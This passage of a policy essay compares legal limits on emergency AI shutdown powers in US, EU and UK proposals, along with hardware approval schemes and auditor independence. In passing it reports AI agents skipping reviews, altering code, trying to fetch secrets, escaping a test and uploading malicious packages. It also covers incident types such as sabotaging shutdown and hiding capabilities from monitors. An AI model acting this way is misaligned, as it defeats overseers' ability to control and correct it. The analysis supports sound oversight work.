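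If rival blocs cannot trust any common design, Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two supervising processors in each device, one from each bloc, and locking the device whenever their outputs differ. Neither bloc could then use a hidden route to get a forbidden computation past the other's processor. They give 10 per cent as an example of the total extra cost, compared with 5 per cent for a single processor. The design protects less well against secret shutdowns than against secret exemptions, because a bloc that could secretly make its own processor disagree could disable the device.

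The hidden-route objection is a strong reason not to rely on shared signatures alone, but not a decisive reason to reject FlexHEG. Its likely buyers already trust a manufacturer, usually with much less opportunity to inspect the product than FlexHEG would give them. Commercial hardware already offers some of FlexHEG's security features, but the internationally trusted version is still a proposal.

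### Several signatures for one training run

Several states or companies could also approve each large training run, though nobody has built a prototype of such a system. A developer would submit the planned size and safety tests, the approvers would sign, and the chips would start the run only after checking for the required number of valid signatures.

The choice of approvers matters even more here than for general rules, because each decision affects one identifiable developer. Suppose four competitors vote on a rival's safe run, three must approve, and each independently has a 50 per cent chance of refusing for commercial reasons. The run has a 31 per cent chance of going ahead. The competitors might also agree to approve each other's plans without looking closely, in which case dangerous runs would pass as easily as safe ones.

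It would be safer to require one signature each from groups with different interests, such as a government, an independent testing body and an organisation that represents users. An improper approval would then require all three to collude. But each group would also have a veto, and each would have to see enough of the plan to judge it without learning the developer's commercial secrets.

Requiring several keyholders to agree works better for approving training runs than for emergency stops, because developers plan large runs months ahead. A two-week wait for signatures would cost the developer money but would not leave dangerous AI agents running. For emergencies, a legislature could let one official order a stop for a few days and require several independent signatures to extend it. This would limit how long an official could misuse the power alone, although a few days could still be enough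 to win an election or ruin a small company.

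## Which legal limits restrain the holder, and do AI shutdown laws contain them?

A law that lets one official stop an AI system on her own authority can still limit how she uses it. Emergency laws use eight main limits. Each makes misuse less rewarding, shorter or more likely to be punished, but also makes an honest official's work harder.

| Limit | How it restrains the holder | Drawback in a real emergency |
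|---|---|---|
| Narrow trigger | a court can compare the order with a specific event or test result | dangers that the drafters did not foresee fall outside it |
| Written reasons | the holder cannot easily invent a better justification later | writing takes time, and the reasons may help attackers |
| Automatic expiry | the order ends unless somebody acts to keep it | a dangerous system may restart because of a missed deadline |
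| Approval by a second body | the holder must persuade people who may not share the gain | the second body may be slow or divided |
| Fast court review | the target can end an unlawful order before most of the harm | judges may have to rule before engineers understand the danger |
| Public reporting | outsiders can spot a pattern across several orders | reports may reveal weaknesses |
| Compensation | the target recovers its losses, and misuse costs the government money | officials may hesitate to stop anything expensive |
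| No self-exemption | the holder bears the restrictions it imposes on others | the government may lose a defensive system when it needs one |

### Reasons that a court can test

A narrow trigger and written reasons work best together, because a judge can then compare what the law requires, what the official claimed and what the evidence shows.

In March 2018, for example, the US Commerce Secretary, Wilbur Ross, decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He wrote that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting rights. Documents from the resulting lawsuits showed that Ross had wanted the question much earlier, and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it. In June 2019 the Supreme Court found by 5 votes to 4 that his stated reason was contrived, and the government soon dropped the question.

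The challengers won because they could compare Ross's explanation with his department's internal records. They also had time, since the census was two years away when he announced his decision. A developer whose model is already offline has much less time. An official could give the reasons for a shutdown confidentially to the developer and a judge if publishing them would help attackers.

### An emergency that began in 1979

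The National Emergencies Act of 1976 shows that an expiry date can be a weak limit on emergency powers. Congress passed it because several old emergencies, one of them from 1933, were still giving presidents extra powers. Under the act, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and Congress is supposed to consider every six months whether to end it.

The president can renew an emergency by publishing a notice, without anyone's consent. The oldest one still in force dates from November 1979, when Iranian students were holding US diplomats hostage in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents of both parties have renewed the emergency every year because sanctions against Iran depend on it. More than 40 national emergencies are now in force. Their age shows that renewal has become routine, but it does not prove misuse, since many of them also support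 sanctions that Congress broadly favours.

Congress originally gave itself the power to end an emergency by a vote of both houses, which the president could not veto. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about another law, that such votes are unconstitutional. Since then, Congress has needed the president's signature to end an emergency, or a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto.

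In 2019 both houses of Congress voted twice to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. He vetoed both resolutions, and Congress did not override either veto. The first emergency that Congress ended was the one for COVID-19, in April 2023, when President Biden was already planning to end it the following month.

The House has also found a way to avoid voting. The act gives it a fixed number of days to deal with a resolution to end an emergency. In March 2025 the House decided that, for the emergencies behind the new tariffs on Canada and Mexico, no day in the rest of that year's session would count as a calendar day.

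Even large majorities in Congress would not be enough to override a veto if they fell short of two-thirds. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the November 2026 elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). An override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes.

An expiry date is stronger if only someone other than the holder can renew the order. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, emergency regulations last at most 30 days, and they lapse seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both houses approve them. But the government did not use this act during the pandemic. It imposed lockdowns mainly under a looser public health law, which let ministers act first and get Parliament's approval later. Looser laws also let governments in other countries avoid stricter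 ones during the pandemic.

### More than a year of unlawful tariffs

President Trump's emergency tariffs tested the courts. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency "regulate" imports. No president had used it to impose tariffs until February 2025, when Trump taxed goods from China, citing the trade in fentanyl. In April he imposed tariffs on most of the world, citing the US trade deficit.

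| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 February 2025 | the first of these tariffs takes effect |
| 14 April | a group of small businesses sues in the Court of International Trade |
| 28 May | the court rules the tariffs unlawful and orders the government to stop collecting them |
| 29 May | an appeals court lets the government keep collecting them during its appeal |
| 29 August | the appeals court agrees, by 7 to 4, that the tariffs are unlawful |
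| 20 February 2026 | the Supreme Court rules against the tariffs, by 6 to 3 |

The first court ruled in only 44 days, fast for a case of this size, but the government collected the tariffs for 381 days. The appeals court suspended the first court's order the next day, and after its own ruling in August it left the tariffs in place while the government went to the Supreme Court. The appeals judges did this because, if they had stopped the tariffs and the government had then won, it would have lost revenue and bargaining power it was entitled to. A judge considering an AI shutdown order would face a similar choice, with a possible catastrophe on one side instead of lost revenue.

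By the time of the final ruling in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, importers had paid well over $100 billion in tariffs. The government had also used the tariffs to obtain trade concessions from Japan, the European Union and others, which the ruling did not cancel. Gains like these survive even a quick reversal. The Supreme Court left the question of refunds to the lower courts. Refunds go to the companies that paid the tariffs, not to customers who paid higher prices because of them.

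Within hours of losing in court, Trump announced a new worldwide tariff of 10 per cent under the Trade Act of 1974. That law caps the rate at 15 per cent and ends such tariffs after 150 days unless Congress extends them. It took a year, but the courts moved the president from a power with no fixed limits to one with a maximum rate and an expiry date, which is a considerable achievement.

The litigation was about what the law allowed. Six justices found that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them, so they did not need to decide whether the emergencies were genuine. A court can decide what a word means much more easily than what an official secretly wanted. The two Anthropic rulings, which disagreed on both the wording of the law and the motive, show how hard it is to judge motive.

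### Reports, payments and equal treatment

Some evidence supports public reporting as a restraint. FBI searches for Americans' messages fell steeply after auditors' figures became public. The bureau also changed its search rules in the same period, so publicity is only one possible cause of the drop.

The closest precedent for compensating a company after a shutdown may be the payments made for livestock killed to control disease. Governments commonly pay farmers when they kill healthy animals to stop an epidemic, partly because farmers who expect payment are more willing to report sick animals. An AI company might likewise report a dangerous incident sooner if it knew it would not bear the whole cost of a shutdown. But a company whose carelessness caused the incident should not profit from it, so a legislature might limit payment to orders that a court later finds unjustified. Because taxpayers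 would pay instead of the official who gave the order, compensation would help the target more than it would deter the holder.

There is even less evidence on self-exemption. The argument for banning it rests mostly on incentives, because a government that must pause its own AI project along with everyone else's cannot use the pause to get ahead.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917; U.S. Congress, 2026) contains some of these limits but lacks the ones that seem most important in light of the emergency tariffs. It would apply to companies that offer others an AI system trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. Personal, academic and non-commercial use would be exempt. Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from answering,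 cut off its users or shut it down completely.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide when to use this ability, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency. She would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could stop her. Her order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company would carry it out. The department would get no direct access to the company's servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The power would be harder to misuse secretly because each order would need the cooperation of people outside the government.

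The Secretary can act only after she determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut an AI system down;
- unintended conduct by the system kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
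- the system escapes control, which includes pursuing any goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The second definition is a narrow trigger that a court could check, but the fourth is very broad and has no minimum level of harm. AI agents often do things nobody asked for, most of them minor. In *Cyber security*, Miller, whose company monitors its own agents, reports that they changed colleagues' code, skipped required reviews and in one case tried to fetch secrets from live systems. Similar behaviour by a large company's model could satisfy the fourth definition. An official looking for a reason to act against a particular developer would probably find one, and could ignore the same behaviour in a friendlier company's model.

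The breadth is also well justified. An AI system that hides its abilities from its monitors may be extremely dangerous before it has hurt anyone, and a law that applied only after 10 deaths would come too late. A drafter could keep the early trigger but narrow it by requiring evidence that the behaviour could plausibly lead to deaths or damage on that scale.

The trigger may also be too narrow, because all four kinds of incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the question of whether the bill would have applied to the July break-in at Hugging Face, which prompted the bill and began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exception ended when the agents escaped.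 But it does not define "other structured testing", so a company could argue that the exception still applied.

### Who could be cut off, and for how long?

Besides shutting down whole models, the Secretary could order a developer to suspend an account or user that she identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or the company's terms of service. She would first need a covered incident, and the suspension would have to be proportionate to it. Within those limits, she could order a developer to cut off one newspaper or campaign group and leave everyone else connected. Only the developer could appeal under the bill, so the user would have to find another legal route.

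An order lasts until the Secretary withdraws it or a court overturns it. That is a weaker limit than even the National Emergencies Act sets, since the Act requires the president to publish a renewal every year.

The Secretary, who made the decision, is also the first to review it. The company has 48 hours to ask her to reconsider, and she has five days to reply. If she doesn't reply, the request is denied. The order stays in force throughout. This first stage alone can take seven days, which is longer than the five-day break-even point in the earlier illustration of when misuse is worthwhile.

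The company also has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision. On 9 March 2026, Anthropic asked the same court to overturn its exclusion from defence contracts, and the court ruled 200 days later. The court could act faster if a model used by millions of people were offline, but the bill does not require it to.

A company that defies an emergency order faces a penalty of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. At the higher rate, the smallest company the bill covers would lose a year's revenue from its AI system in 25 days. The department must hold a hearing before it imposes either penalty. But the bill contains no penalty for officials who misuse the power and no compensation for companies they wrongly shut down.

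The Secretary must report each order to Congress and explain the determination behind it. The bill sets no deadline for this report and does not require anyone to publish it. It also exempts from freedom of information laws any non-public information that companies submit. That protects commercial secrets, but it would make it harder for journalists to compare how the Secretary treats different companies.

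The revenue test excludes most government projects. A model that an agency trains for its own use earns nothing from outside customers, so the Secretary could not stop it under this bill, even if it did the same thing as a private model that she could stop. She can also change which companies and systems the bill covers, because it requires her to update those definitions every year. She must consider certain factors, including a system's capabilities and the burden on small businesses, but may add any others she thinks relevant.

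### The bill's supporters and critics

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports support from five advocacy groups, including ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute, and says the sponsors also cited the government's action of 12 June, the day of the order against Anthropic. Their case is strong in one respect, because the government has already used an export law to shut down a frontier model, and the realistic alternative to a dedicated shutdown law may be another improvised order with fewer rules.

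However, the bill would not prevent such orders, because it does not rule out suspending a model under other laws. The jailbreak of Fable 5 would probably not have counted as a covered incident, since a user had bypassed the model's safeguards and the model had not escaped anyone's control, but officials could still have used export law. A legislature that wants its limits to be effective also has to stop officials from suspending models under laws with looser limits.

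Business users worry about continuity, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion article by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, argues that large organisations run thousands of connected models and services, so shutting them down to stop one agent would do more damage than the incident. It adds that an emergency power would not have prevented this year's incidents, which came from badly configured tests and poor monitoring.

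The bill partly addresses this objection by requiring the Secretary to consider a graduated system, in which a company might first slow a model down, disable one capability or move customers to an earlier version. A shutdown power is also meant to limit an incident more than to prevent it. According to the same article, a swarm of agents uploaded more than 2,000 malicious software packages to a public library in May, and an order could interrupt that kind of activity partway through. But a company has 15 days to report an incident, so the department might learn of it long after the uploads had ended.

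By 5 October the bill had at least 11 cosponsors, including two Republicans, according to the tracking site PolicyRisk. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth most senior post, called it "a common sense idea" in an interview and wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. Otherwise he will have to reintroduce it. Lau and colleagues describe a similar plan from the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders. It would let the government halt the deployment of AI models with catastrophic risks.

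### The European Commission's power to recall a model

The European Union can already remove AI models from its market. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models such as Claude or GPT, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Providers of the most capable models must also, in TechRadar's summary, assess risks continuously, maintain adequate cybersecurity and report serious incidents promptly.

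The Commission would normally proceed in stages:

1. It asks the developer for documents and information, and states its legal basis and purpose.
2. If the answers are not enough, or if it suspects a serious risk across the Union, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states.
3. It may open a structured dialogue, in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.
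4. It can ask the developer to comply with the rules, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it.

The word "ask" is misleading, because a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

The act sets a lower threshold for the most drastic measure, a withdrawal or recall, than for a milder one. The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if its evaluation has produced a "serious and substantiated concern". A withdrawal or recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". A court would also consider whether the measure was proportionate, as EU law requires, but the drafters could have attached the stricter condition to withdrawals and recalls.

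The EU procedure protects developers better than the American bill does. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a decision and normally give the developer at least 10 working days to respond before adopting it. In an urgent case, it can act first and hear the developer afterwards. The developer then has two months to challenge the decision in the EU's General Court. The measure stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it, and a recall has no fixed end date.

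A public body that develops a general-purpose model falls under the same rules as a company, although the act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission is not competing to build a frontier model, so it has less to gain from a selective recall than a government with its own project. It could still be tempted to use a recall to favour European developers over American ones or to gain leverage in a trade dispute.

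Its critics complain more about delay than about abuse. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 11 per cent of model releases in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK. Some of those delays may have had nothing to do with regulation, but they also hurt defenders of computer systems, who want the newest models too.

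### Britain's last-resort power

Britain's Parliament considered a more drastic power, which the government rejected. *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (UK Parliament, 2026), a proposed amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would have let the government give a minister the power to shut down a data centre or an AI system running in one. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed it, with support from other Labour MPs and from Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent MPs.

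The trigger was narrower than the American bill's. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an important network had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that this had created a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life.

The minister would have had to give Parliament a report with reasons within seven days, and then try to arrange a debate. The order could have continued without Parliament's approval. The amendment also required regular emergency exercises, which would have reduced the risk of a justified order failing because nobody knew how to carry it out.

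The amendment would have let a data centre ask the High Court to cancel a measure or order compensation, but only when the minister had used a second set of powers, for suspected breaches of the rules. To challenge the shutdown order itself, the operator would have had to rely on ordinary judicial review. The order would have had no expiry date, and the data centre could not have reopened until it had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. If those steps needed the minister's agreement, the minister could have prolonged the shutdown by withholding it.

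The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones brought a similar proposal to the House of Lords in September. He called it a "vital safety net" against a runaway system, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government rejected the proposal, and ministers argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere or others developed it abroad, according to a BBC report summarised in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

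That is a good argument against banning a model in one country, but a weaker one against an emergency power over agents running in a British data centre. Switching off the machines would stop those copies, though an attack from abroad would continue. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud provider Civo, supported the proposal but told ITPro that Britain's dependence on foreign suppliers already gives other countries "an effective kill switch" over its infrastructure. His company would gain if British customers bought less from those suppliers.

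On 19 October the government proposed its own amendment to the same bill, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen. Smith reports that it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and punish those that refuse. This monitoring power is harder to use against a critic in public than a shutdown right, but easier to use for gathering information.

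The clause's trigger, an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, is vague. Miller reports that when MPs debated the clause in November, Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example, and he replied that he might have to write to her. Smith objects that the government introduced such a broad power at the last stage for substantial amendments, leaving very little time for scrutiny. Miller, however, complains that the clause does too little because it leaves the reporting of near misses voluntary.

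At the end of November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement that people must always be able to step in when AI goes wrong (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*). He plans to pursue this during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027.

### The three powers compared

| Limit | AI Kill Switch Act (US bill) | EU AI Act (in force) | Sobel amendment (UK, rejected) |
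|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow trigger | partly: 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, but also any unintended goal | weak for a recall | yes: catastrophic risk after a security breach |
| Written reasons | in a report to Congress, with no deadline | yes, to the developer | yes, to Parliament within 7 days |
| Automatic expiry | no | no | no |
| Second body's approval | no, only consultation | no, though a board is consulted before an evaluation | no, only a debate |
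| Fast court review | no deadline for the court | no deadline for the court | ordinary judicial review for the shutdown order |
| Public reporting | no duty to publish | no specific duty for recalls | yes |
| Compensation | no | only through a separate claim for damages | yes, for some enforcement measures |
| No self-exemption | no: most government projects fall outside | partly: military and security uses fall outside | partly: only systems that serve the public or essential services |

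None of the three has an automatic expiry date or needs a second body's approval. A law could add both by making an order lapse after a few days unless a court extends it. The government would then have to go to court to keep the order, instead of the company having to go to court to end it. If a judge refused too readily, a dangerous system might restart, so the law could let the government apply again as soon as it had new evidence.

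### Who chooses the auditor?

These laws would restrict a company's models, but they do little about a company that uses its shutdown right or monitoring for its own advantage. An outside auditor could help by examining, for example, whether a developer had applied its rules equally to a competitor and a friendly customer, or had read a rival's prompts. Whether the auditor would report what it found depends largely on who chooses it, pays it and can dismiss it.

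A field experiment in India shows how much this matters. Industrial plants in Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to change this arrangement for a random half of 473 plants. Their auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely than the others to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Smoke is also easier to remeasure than an AI model's hidden abilities.

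The largest American commitment so far leaves the companies with much of this power. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that broke its promise by dismissing a critical auditor would not be breaking the law.

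The board committee could make a difference. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, a 2002 US law moved the choice of a listed company's financial auditor from its managers to a committee of independent directors. It also created a public board to inspect the auditors. But an AI company's directors may still share the company's interest in a clean report, and the accord has no comparable inspector. Trump said he would appoint somebody to oversee the accord. If that person could influence which auditors the companies hire, the president would gain a way to pressure a company he disliked.

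Embedded evaluators would work inside the company and see its systems before release. Dario Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), committed Anthropic to accepting them, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators can notice things the company would never report, such as a decision to cut off a competitor. But if the company can end the arrangement, they have a reason to stay on good terms with its staff. Fixed terms, with dismissal only for a published reason, would give them more freedom to criticise.

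State legislators have tried to regulate such auditors. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have had the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Developers could still have chosen among the approved organisations, which might have competed by being lenient. AB 1405, another California bill from that year, would require AI auditors to register with the state and let people report their misconduct. This would help expose bad auditors but would not change who pays them.

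Congress may override measures of this kind, including Illinois's SB 315. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), it would require companies that train the most capable models to submit to review by independent verification organisations. But Broadband Breakfast reports that the original text would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas, including third-party audits. In November Trahan proposed to keep state laws that protect people better than the federal one. She had not published a new text by 26 November, and Obernolte had not agreed to the change.

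A government can also do the checking itself. Burnham has offered AI companies independent evaluations by Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body that the companies neither pay nor choose. But they can decline the offer, and a government that buys AI for its own use is not a neutral judge of its suppliers. It might be safer to charge every large developer a fee, assign evaluators by lot from an approved list, and prevent either the developer or a minister from removing an evaluator alone. This would need many more qualified people than now exist outside the companies, and those who have worked for one developer might have to stay away from its competitors.
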